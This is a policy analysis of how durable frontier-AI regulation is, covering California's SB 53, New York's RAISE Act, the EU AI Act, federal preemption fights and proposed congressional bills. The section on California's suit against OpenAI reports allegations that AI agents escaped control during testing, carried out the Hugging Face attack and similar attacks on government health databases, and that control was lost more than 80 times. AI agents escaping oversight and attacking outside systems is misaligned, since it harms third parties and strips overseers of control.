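The Commission endorsed a voluntary code of practice as a way for companies to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the act.

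| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties apply to | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 | Over 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Proposed | January 2025 | March 2025 | April 2021 |
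| First binding date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| Time taken | 12 months | 22 months | 4 years 3 months |

A developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million under the European law, but at most $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. However, the Commission could not fine providers of these models until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission has therefore had the power to fine them for at most four months, and a fine within that time would have been unusually quick.

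### Postponement in Brussels and Denver

The EU delayed other parts of the AI Act. The act's heaviest duties outside the general-purpose rules concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and were due to begin in August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in 2026 legislators moved the start to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices. They left the frontier developers' duties in place.

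In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI, covering decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. The law required developers and users of such systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before its start date of February 2026. They could not agree on how, so in August 2025 they postponed it to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, before the law had taken effect, they replaced it with a lighter one that mainly requires telling people when software influences a decision about them. The new law starts on 1 January 2027.

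Legislators had given companies the usual time to prepare, and the companies used part of it to lobby. Experience in New York, Colorado and the EU shows that a statute is most vulnerable between its signing and its first binding date, when no organised group yet depends on it and the firms it will cover have strong reason to press for changes. California's SB 53 took effect only three months after it was signed, and it has not changed.

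### A 99–1 vote and an executive order

In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Supporters chose a budget bill because it cannot be filibustered. To satisfy the Senate's rules for such bills, senators rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Republican governors and state attorneys general of both parties objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. Opposition was probably weaker than the vote suggests, since some senators who favoured the ban abandoned it only after a last-minute compromise collapsed.

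President Trump then tried to get much of the same result without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that it told agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. The order used several tools:

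- The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force to sue over state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the most burdensome state laws. States with such laws would lose access to any BEAD broadband money left after networks were paid for, which officials expected to be roughly half of the $42 billion programme.
- Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own discretionary grants.
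- The FCC was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal law on deception overrides state requirements.

An executive order with no statute behind it cannot preempt state law. The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law, and a valid agency rule can preempt state law because a statute authorises it. President George W. Bush told state courts to obey an international court's ruling about Mexican prisoners, but in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that Texas could ignore him because Congress had not made the ruling binding. Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI for the order to enforce. The FCC's part of the order is also weak because the agency has struggled to establish authority even over broadband providers, and AI developers are further from its remit.

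The task force therefore has to persuade judges that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. One argument is that a state may not regulate commerce beyond its borders. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), which let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs even though nearly all the pigs were raised outside the state. Free speech is a better argument against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both compel companies to publish safety information. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they treat categories such as hate speech. But a safety report on a company's own product is closer to ordinary commercial disclosure, which courts usually let governments require. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block another state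 law, which requires AI developers to describe their training data, although xAI argued that it compelled speech.

xAI sued in April 2026 to block Colorado's 2024 discrimination law, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it pushed companies to adjust results by race and sex while exempting efforts to increase diversity. This argument did not depend on the executive order. Legislators replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled on it. The suit added to the pressure on them, but the department was not mainly responsible for the change, since legislators had been trying to rewrite the law for two years.

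The broadband condition faces the same objection as NTIA's condition on net neutrality, that Congress never authorised it. The objection is stronger because the Senate considered tying broadband money to state AI laws and voted 99–1 to remove the provision from the bill. In *Youngstown*, the justices counted it against President Truman that Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize plants and had declined.

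The order has not displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Cooley advised companies in March 2026 to keep complying with both until Congress or the courts act, and noted that the White House was by then asking Congress for preemption. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Both laws let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard if the state approves one, though developers would still have to report incidents.

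### California's suit against OpenAI

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, so California turned to much older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, just under four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

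The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on an 1872 civil-code provision on public nuisances. Neither mentions AI. In the unfair-competition claim, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, while it ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. The nuisance claim concerns danger to people who never bought anything from OpenAI. The complaint says that OpenAI and others have since identified similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases of health information, and that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

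Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. He wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up the resulting profits (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. The allegation about its promises seems harder for it to answer, because accidents at other laboratories do not show that OpenAI's assurances were true.

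General statutes have advantages here. Bonta did not need a new law or a threshold measured in computing operations. SB 53 expressly leaves other legal duties in place, so complying with it is no defence to claims under other laws. The federal task force would also find it hard to portray a ban on deceiving the public as a burdensome AI law, because the ban applies to every business in California. Republican officials use the same approach. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over harm to ChatGPT users, alleging deceptive practices under state law, negligence and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

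California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*), compared with as much as $1 million under SB 53. But the total could be large because courts may count each misleading communication as a violation. Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million for misleading marketing of surgical mesh under the law the state is using against OpenAI and a related law.

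Unlike a reporting statute, a suit of this kind comes after the harm, and it gives officials information only if the company hands it over or a judge forces it to. Relying on deception law also gives companies a reason to promise less. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises AI companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check them against what they tell regulators. SB 53 partly solves this problem by requiring large developers to publish commitments.

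Courts also disagree about how far public nuisance extends. California judges accepted a nuisance claim against companies that had promoted lead paint, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. The lead-paint case began in 2000 and ended in a settlement in 2019. Unless Bonta wins an early injunction, OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved several times before a court decides whether testing them was a nuisance.

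## The cases compared, and what larger counts show

The table below compares 22 of the policies described so far. Time to first binding effect runs from the event that prompted the policy, or from the first official step where no single event stands out. The other times run from the day officials signed, published or adopted the policy.

| Policy | Instrument | Time to first binding effect | First loss in court | Time to reversal | Who reversed it |
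|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok ban, 2020 | Executive order | Never took effect | 7 weeks | 10 months | Next president |
| Reports on large AI training runs, 2023 | Executive order | 14 months after ChatGPT | None | 15 months | Next president |
| Controls on two Claude models, 2026 | Is-informed letter | 3 days after release | None | 18 days | Same administration |
| Genetic engineering Guidelines, 1976 | Funding condition | 23 months after scientists' letter | 8 years (one field test) | In force, relaxed | – |
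| Stem cell limit, 2001 | Funding condition | 33 months after first human lines | None | 7 years 7 months | Next president |
| Pathogen research policy, 2024 | Funding condition | Never took effect | None | 12 months | Next president |
| Encryption rule, 1996 | Agency rule | 45 days after the order | 8 months | 3 years | Same administration |
| Encryption rule, 2000 | Agency rule | 4 months after announcement | None | In force, loosened | – |
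| Crop rule, 1987 | Agency rule | 1 year after framework | None against the rule itself | 33 years (restored 2024) | Later administration |
| Crop rule, 2020 | Agency rule | 16 years after first notice | 4 years 6 months | 4 years 6 months | Court |
| Net neutrality, 2010 | Agency rule | 4 years after Comcast reports | 3 years | 3 years | Court |
| Net neutrality, 2015 | Agency rule | 17 months after 2014 ruling | None | 2 years 10 months | Next president's FCC |
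| Net neutrality, 2024 | Agency rule | Never took effect | 3 months | 8 months | Court |
| Broadband privacy, 2016 | Agency rule | Main duty never took effect | None | 5 months | Congress |
| Chip controls on China, 2022 | Agency rule | 2 months after first letters | None | In force, loosened | – |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Agency rule | Main duties never took effect | None | 4 months | Next administration |
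| Internet indecency ban, 1996 | Statute | On signing | 1 week | 17 months | Supreme Court |
| Section 230, 1996 | Statute | 9 months after *Prodigy* ruling | None | In force, narrowed 2018 | – |
| Food disclosure, 2016 | Statute | 7 years 8 months after Vermont's law | 9 years (USDA's rule) | In force | – |
| TikTok sale-or-ban law, 2024 | Statute | 4 years 5 months after first order | None | Unenforced after 9 months | Next president |
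| California's SB 53, 2025 | State statute | 15 months after SB 1047 veto | None | In force | – |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | State statute | Due January 2027 | None | Rewritten after 3 months | Same legislature |

Sixteen of the 22 policies ended, went unenforced or lost their original terms. A new president or his appointees were responsible for seven of these reversals, courts for four, and the government that had made the policy for three. Fourteen of the 22 never lost in court, although two of those are state laws barely a year old.

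Export rules are exempt from prior public comment, and the three that took hold did so within four months. The other four agency rules that took hold needed one to sixteen years. Export rules are also easy to withdraw, as the Diffusion Rule was. They are closer to executive orders than to net neutrality rules in speed and reversibility.

Congress's auditors found that rulemaking took four years on average. At that pace, an agency that began work on a rule on inauguration day would finish as the president's term ended.

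### How often presidents revoke orders

Executive orders last longer on average than their reputation suggests. Presidents have revoked only about a quarter of the non-ceremonial orders signed between 1937 and January 2021. *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower 2017) used a survival model to estimate how long orders from 1937 to 2013 lasted and what changed their risk of revocation. The results support the common view that an order is more likely to be revoked when the sitting president disagrees with the one who signed it. Thrower also argued that orders signed under divided government, when the president's opponents control at least part of Congress, tend to be more moderate and so last longer.

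The effects are moderate. Among the same orders from 1937 to early 2021, the average chance of revocation during the next full presidential term is about 11 percent. That chance rises by roughly 4.5 percentage points if the successor is from the other party, and by about 3 if the order was signed under unified government. A new president gains little by revoking an order whose effects he cannot undo, and presidents have revoked only 21 percent of orders that directly sold land, moved equipment or committed public property to some use, compared with 30 percent of orders that set policy for the future.

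These data are a weak guide to whether a contested technology order would survive. Many orders are housekeeping that no successor cares about, which raises the survival rate. Many revocations are housekeeping too. In 1986 President Reagan revoked more than 360 obsolete orders with one signature. Those make up about 23 percent of all the revocations in Thrower's original data, and her main estimates weaken without them.

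Recent presidents have also revoked their predecessors' orders faster and in larger numbers. *Between Two Fires*, a study of how long orders last, reports that George W. Bush revoked 25 Clinton orders in his first year. Obama revoked nine of Bush's orders on taking office, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017. On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda at once, including the AI order. An average going back to 1937 therefore probably understates the risk to an AI order that the other party dislikes.

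### How long statutes last

Congress repeals major laws regularly, but in bursts. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, built a list of major repeals from 1877 to 2012 out of old newspapers and reference works, because no government publication lists them. Their survival model found that repeals are most likely when the majority party is ideologically united and has just regained power after a long time in the minority. These conditions reinforce each other. When Republicans won both houses in 1994 after decades mostly out of power, a one-standard-deviation increase in their unity would have raised the probability of a repeal by 208 percent, according to the model. That increase is relative, so a repeal could still have been unlikely. Tax laws and wartime laws were especially likely to be repealed, while disagreement between the House and the Senate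 made repeal less likely.

Congress amends statutes more often than it repeals them. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, examined how long significant laws last before Congress changes them, and found that laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than those made by strong, unified ones. Thrower expected the opposite for executive orders, with divided government helping an order survive. A likely reason for the difference is that a president facing a hostile Congress signs a milder order, which gives his successor less to object to. A law negotiated between rival parties contains provisions that each side accepted reluctantly, and either may reopen the bargain when it gains the votes. Bipartisan support may therefore help a bill pass without protecting its terms from later amendment.

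In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003 and recorded when Congress cut its funding or ended it. Changes in the partisan make-up of Congress strongly affected whether programmes survived and how large they remained. A count of repeals would miss a programme that kept its statute but lost most of its money.

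Parts of a statute can be repealed before they take effect. Scheffler (2024), a legal scholar, calls such provisions of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 its "ghosts". Congress and the courts repealed or cut back several of the health law's most important provisions, some of which had never taken effect. For example, a tax on expensive employer health plans was due to start in 2018, but Congress postponed it twice and repealed it in December 2019 before any of it was collected. Scheffler attributes such losses partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which choices that help a law pass can make it easier to repeal or weaken later. A delayed start date is an obvious example, and it also gave Colorado and New York time to change the original terms of their AI laws.

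### Agencies created by statute and by order

The most direct test of whether legal form matters comes from government agencies, because both Congress and presidents create them. *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (David Lewis, 2004) covers 423 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. Congress created 42 percent by statute, and presidents or departments created the rest by executive action. By the end of 1997 the government had ended or substantially reorganised 250 of the agencies. The median agency lasted ten years.

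Lewis estimated how each feature of an agency's design changed its expected life, allowing for differences such as the agency's function, its size and whether Congress and the president belonged to different parties when it began. Creation by statute made an agency's typical life about 60 percent longer. It raised the chance of reaching fifteen years by 10 to 15 percentage points and the chance of reaching fifty years by 20 to 30.

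Agencies that could bypass the White House's review of their budgets had close to a 60 percent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 20 percent for the rest. Requiring appointments to be balanced between the parties more than doubled the chance. Fixed terms for leaders had a smaller and less certain effect, raising the chance from about 25 to 35 percent. Fixed terms probably help even less now that *Trump v. Slaughter* has ended most commissioners' job protection.

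Political change still put agencies at risk, whatever their design. An agency's yearly risk of ending rose by 65 percent when the White House passed to a different party from the one that held it at the agency's creation. The risk was about 60 percent higher when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress than under divided control.

These figures measure whether an organisation survives, not whether its work continues. When the government closes an agency, it nearly always gives the agency's tasks to another, but Lewis still counted the closure as an ending. He did not count simple renamings as endings, so the AI testing centre would count as having survived both of its renamings, even though its work changed.

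Howell and Lewis (2002), in *Agencies by Presidential Design*, found in a similar set of 425 agencies that those created by executive action also had significantly less protection from presidential control. Lewis's later estimates try to separate the effect of creation by statute from the effects of several such protections, but the two occur together so often that their effects cannot be cleanly separated. A bill that wrote the testing centre into law without protecting its budget or leadership might therefore give it less security than the overall record of statutory agencies suggests.

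### How agency rules fare in court

Most major rules are never challenged in court. A major rule is, roughly, one with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million. *Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts*, by Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto, covers all 1,870 major rules that agencies issued between 1996 and the end of Trump's first term. Opponents challenged 397 of them, about one in five. This gives a better picture than earlier studies, which began with court opinions and so left out the rules that nobody challenged.

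Among the 320 challenged rules that reached a judicial opinion, courts upheld 49 percent in full. Earlier studies had usually put the government's success rate at 60 to 70 percent. The rate fell from 63 percent for the Clinton administration's major rules to 31 percent for those of Trump's first term. By early 2025 courts had upheld about 40 percent of the Biden administration's challenged major rules, with many cases still pending. Challengers also sued more often, taking 28 percent of the first Trump administration's major rules to court, compared with 17 percent of Clinton's.

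How often opponents challenge major rules varies widely by agency. They challenged 76 percent of EPA's but only 18 percent of the health department's. EPA won outright in 36 percent of its cases, or 62 percent if partial wins that left the rule in place also count.

The FCC won nearly three-quarters of its cases, but courts rejected three of its six main net neutrality actions between 2002 and 2024. The challenge rate for ordinary major rules is low, but a frontier AI rule would probably attract a challenge, as net neutrality did, because the companies it covered would be few, rich and directly affected.

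More careful agencies could have avoided many of the first Trump administration's court losses. Davis Noll, in *Tired of Winning*, found that its agencies consistently exceeded their statutory powers and skipped required procedures, and she concluded that judges' ideology did not adequately explain the losses. Dimenstein and colleagues also found that judges appointed by Democratic and Republican presidents upheld major rules equally often. Bloomberg Law published a tally showing 78 losses in which agencies had failed to explain their decisions properly and 26 in which they had failed to follow notice-and-comment requirements. But greater care takes time, which can push rules past the next election.

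### Losing in court and getting the policy anyway

Second-term lawsuits are much more numerous and cover not only rules but also firings, immigration, grant terminations and other actions. *Milestone Crossed* (Goodman, 2026) reports that Just Security's tracker of cases against Trump administration policies passed 1,000 in November 2026. Plaintiffs had obtained some relief in 66 percent of the cases with a ruling, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Policy Lawsuits Top 1,000 as Courts Block Actions in Many Cases* (2026). That figure includes temporary orders, so it cannot be compared with the share of major rules that courts finally upheld or rejected.

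The government's results improve as cases move up through the courts. *In First Year, Trump Lost Most Cases But Often Won Appeals* (Bayles, 2026) reviewed more than 400 lawsuits and found almost two losses for every win overall, with a better record on appeal. According to *New York Times* figures for the same year, cited in The Contrarian's *Donald Trump Is Losing in Court*, the administration lost 75 percent of 431 cases in district court but only 49 percent of the 156 it had appealed. The Supreme Court sided with the administration in 21 of 27 emergency orders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions*. Government lawyers choose which losses to appeal and pick their best cases, so these rates do not show how all the cases would have fared on appeal.

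An early court loss is therefore a poor predictor of whether a policy will stop. Political Wire's *Trump Finds Ways Around Adverse Court Rulings* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report that the administration repeatedly found ways to do what it wanted despite losing in court at an unprecedented rate. The 1990s encryption export controls also outlasted several adverse rulings.

### When Congress cancels rules

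By the Congressional Research Service's count, Congress has used the Congressional Review Act to overturn 43 rules: one in 2001, 16 in the Congress that began in 2017, three in the Congress that began in 2021 and 23 in the current one. Each time, this was the first Congress after the presidency changed parties, and the new president's party led both houses. Republican presidents signed 40 of the 43 resolutions.

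Congress rarely overturns agency rules. Agencies issued about 1,870 major rules between 1996 and January 2021, and Congress had overturned only 17 rules of any size by then. But the risk falls almost entirely on rules finished late in a presidency that then passes to the other party. It is highest for rules that impose duties on business, which Republicans are more likely to want to remove. A rule requiring AI developers to report their safety tests would face this higher risk if a Democratic administration finished it late and a Republican one followed.

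### Support comes before the statute

Comparing how long policies last under executive action and under statute is misleading if popular policies are more likely to become statutes. By the time a bill becomes law, few people with power strongly oppose it, so the same policy might well have lasted as an executive order. Counts of how long statutes last also leave out the failed bills on recombinant DNA, encryption and net neutrality.

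Lewis's study of agencies reduces this problem without eliminating it. He controlled for an agency's function and the political conditions at its creation, and statutory agencies still lasted longer. But he had no measure of how much support an agency had from the people it served, which he acknowledged would be the ideal measure. If well-supported agencies were more likely to get a statute, his figures overstate the effect of the statute itself.

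The bias could also run in the other direction, making statutes look weaker and orders stronger than they are. Lewis argues that legislators protect an agency from presidential control when they expect to disagree with the current president or later ones. Congress may therefore write its strongest protections into the policies most likely to come under attack. Presidents also issue many orders on routine matters that nobody later wants to revoke.

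The best way to separate the effect of legal form from that of political support would be to compare the same policy under an executive order and under a statute. Biden's AI policies come close, because a statute required the guidance on agencies' use of AI but not the reports on training runs. But the reports burdened private companies and the guidance governed federal offices, so the two policies had different opponents. TikTok faced an executive order in 2020 and a statute in 2024, but Congress had become much more hostile to the company by then.

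Section 230 is better evidence that the legal form itself matters. The last two presidents both wanted it repealed, and either could have revoked an executive order with the same content in a day.

The choice of cases creates another distortion. Most of the 22 policies are famous, and people remember policies that produced lawsuits, vetoes and abrupt reversals. Eight of the 22 lost at least once in court, while four-fifths of major rules were never challenged. A sample of obscure policies would contain many more that stayed in force. The cases also provide fewer than 22 separate tests, because three are successive versions of net neutrality and Trump's return to office in January 2025 led to the end or suspension of several others.

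The larger samples are also limited because most of their data come from before 2025. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* describes unusually direct use of presidential power that year, including 11 declared emergencies. If presidents now reverse policies more readily than their predecessors did, past survival rates will overstate the durability of every instrument that depends on the White House.

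### Rules that last and statutes that fail

The encryption rule of January 2000 has lasted almost 27 years without a statute of its own, partly because no later administration could realistically recall the products that companies built under it. This fits the finding that presidents are less likely to revoke orders whose effects they cannot undo. It also fits the argument of *Persistent Unilateral Action*, a theoretical paper on interest groups, that a president acting alone can make a policy last by strengthening the groups that support it. Software companies were already powerful before the rule, but after it, almost every online business depended on what it allowed.

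Oversight of frontier AI would not gain this kind of protection so easily. A duty to report safety tests imposes costs on a few companies, while its benefits are spread thinly across the public. If officials stop enforcing it, the reports stop but products keep working. The chip controls on China are a closer precedent because they also restrict companies, but they have defenders in both parties, which reporting duties have so far lacked.

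Counts of repeals leave out other ways that statutes fail. Ragusa and Birkhead note that laws can also end through court rulings, loss of funding or sunset clauses, none of which their repeal data cover. Their list would therefore omit the internet indecency ban, and it would count the TikTok law as fully in effect despite its year without enforcement. A list of published rules would likewise have shown the unenforced Diffusion Rule as fully in effect.

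## Proposed designs for frontier AI oversight that lasts

Earlier technology policies failed in a few recurring ways. An attorney general declined to enforce a statute, officials lifted controls before any judge could rule on them, and new administrations withdrew their predecessors' rules. Some AI bills now in Congress deal with these problems directly, but none has become law. Members have introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but only a few would govern frontier models.

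| Proposal | Main idea | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing centre bill | Puts Commerce's AI testing centre into statute | House Science committee approved it in June |
| Great American AI Act | Audits, a statutory testing centre, three-year preemption | Discussion draft from June |
| FRONTIER Act | Duties by size of developer, emergency orders | Introduced in July, referred to two House committees |
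| Remote Access Security Act | Extends export controls to remote use | Passed the House in January |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Compulsory Energy Department tests before release | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Kill-switch bill | Homeland Security could order a shutdown | Introduced in July |
| American AI Security Act | Compulsory NSA review before release | Introduced on 18 September |
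| Senate negotiators' draft | Duty of care, power to block unsafe models | Under negotiation in September |

All of these bills expire in January 2027, when a new Congress begins, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The House had little time to act on the later ones. In September it left for a six-week recess that ran past the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that it would not act on AI before leaving, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

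### Putting the testing centre into law

The House Science committee voted unanimously on 25 June for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the testing centre into statute under its fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032, twice what Congress provided for 2026. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed.

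David Lewis's figures on federal agencies suggest that a statute would help the centre survive. It would do less about the centre's shortage of money, staff and permanent leaders. Even if the statute authorised funding, Congress would still have to appropriate it.

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, it would authorise $100 million a year for three years, let the centre collect fees from large developers and their auditors, and let it pay experts above the civil-service scale. The centre would have more money, but it would be no more independent because the commerce secretary would still appoint its director.

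The centre's capacity matters even more if testing becomes compulsory. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a proposal that would require the centre to evaluate each model before release but would not let it block the release. Developers could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The Institute concluded that such a requirement is only as binding as the centre's capacity allows. An administration could therefore defeat the law by leaving posts at the centre empty.

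### Duties that an agency can update

Seven weeks after publishing their draft, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced its central part as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and adds duties as they grow:

- Every such developer must publish a report with each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
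- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also retain a verification organisation that the government licenses. This body judges whether the safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

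A new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks through notice and comment, an ambitious deadline for a federal agency, and would review them every year. Developers would have to publish and follow a framework a year after enactment, whether or not the agency had finished its rule. An unwilling agency could therefore weaken the duty but not keep it from taking effect. By contrast, food companies did not have to label genetically engineered ingredients until USDA had written its rule.

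The under secretary could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The sponsors presumably wanted to keep small firms exempt as computing becomes cheaper. But if more efficient training brought a dangerous model below 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could bring it back under the law. An official who disliked the law could also try to weaken it by raising the thresholds. The bill limits this by requiring the thresholds to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, a requirement that a court could enforce.

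Definitions are even harder to get right. The bill treats any "loss of control" of a model as an incident, even if it causes no injury or damage, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack that fell outside California's law. But the sponsors did not define "loss of control." The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting critical cyber incidents, officials still had not settled which incidents count.

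Large developers would still write their own frameworks, within the agency's minimum requirements. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked for government-set safety standards and compulsory independent audits. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) describes one way to do this, in which federal agencies would publish, within six months, a scale of AI hazard levels modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and would place examiners inside the companies. This would make it harder for developers to rely on vague promises, though it assumes that officials can agree in six months on how to measure dangers that the developers themselves dispute.

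The FRONTIER Act would not leave enforcement to the White House alone. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that state attorneys general who opt in could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The TikTok law had no such provision. But if the U.S. attorney general sues over the same breach of the verification duties, the state's case stops, and it resumes only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. A friendly administration might therefore be able to protect a company by suing it and settling cheaply.

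In return, states would lose the power to set their own rules for developers on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. The sponsors' summary names laws in California, New York and Illinois. General laws would still apply, so California could probably continue its suit against OpenAI. The bill doesn't delay preemption, but its federal framework and audit duties begin a year after enactment. A state law could therefore lose force well before its federal replacement applied, as with Vermont's food labels.

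The ARI coalition wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. When the June draft appeared, ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill's main appeal to developers is a single set of rules, which they would not get if Congress let states exceed the federal minimum.

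### A power to block a release

A duty to report does not let officials stop a dangerous model. They could do so under a licensing system, which requires permission before any release, or with a narrower power to intervene when they find a particular danger. If officials are slow to act, licensing delays the developer's release, while a blocking power leaves the public exposed to the danger.

Days before Commerce's letter of 12 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing that the government be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks. He also wanted safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein, who quotes the essay, argues that if the federal government intends to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process.

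The other bills specify less about process, at least in what is publicly known. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, to have the Energy Department test the most powerful models before they reach the market. In September the two senators pressed Senate leaders for a vote. Senate negotiators were meanwhile discussing a duty of care. Under their draft, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), and the federal government could block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The draft would also override state AI laws.

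A House bill by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would give the NSA full access to powerful models before release. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the agency would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Another bill, by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

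The FRONTIER Act comes closest to what Rozenshtein asked for. It would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Broadly, this means a present or impending danger that the model will materially contribute to harm on the scale SB 53 uses, such as over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The procedure works like this:

1. The secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
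2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must hand over the information he relied on, show that adequate evidence supports the order, and rule within 30 days.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and the secretary cannot issue another on the same facts.
4. To keep the restriction, he must issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and he can renew it only by making new findings.
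5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days, and can then appeal.

An is-informed letter lasts until officials withdraw it. Under this bill, a restriction would end unless the secretary produced evidence for it, so delay would help the developer. Courts would also review final orders for arbitrary reasoning, a review from which the 2018 export statute largely exempts Commerce.

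The bill protects developers least in the first weeks. Until the secretary issued a final order, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, and the hearing officer would work for the secretary. The secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment before issuing a final order only if he had already published methods for such assessments, which gives him a reason not to publish any. The bill has the firm deadlines that Judge Fletcher found missing from the encryption rules in 1999, but a developer with a free-speech claim would still have to bring it as a constitutional challenge.

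Opponents of any blocking power worry about who will hold it. After the June controls, the R Street Institute warned that once such a tool has been used, every later administration can use it against any company that becomes inconvenient. The bill partly addresses this concern by making its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

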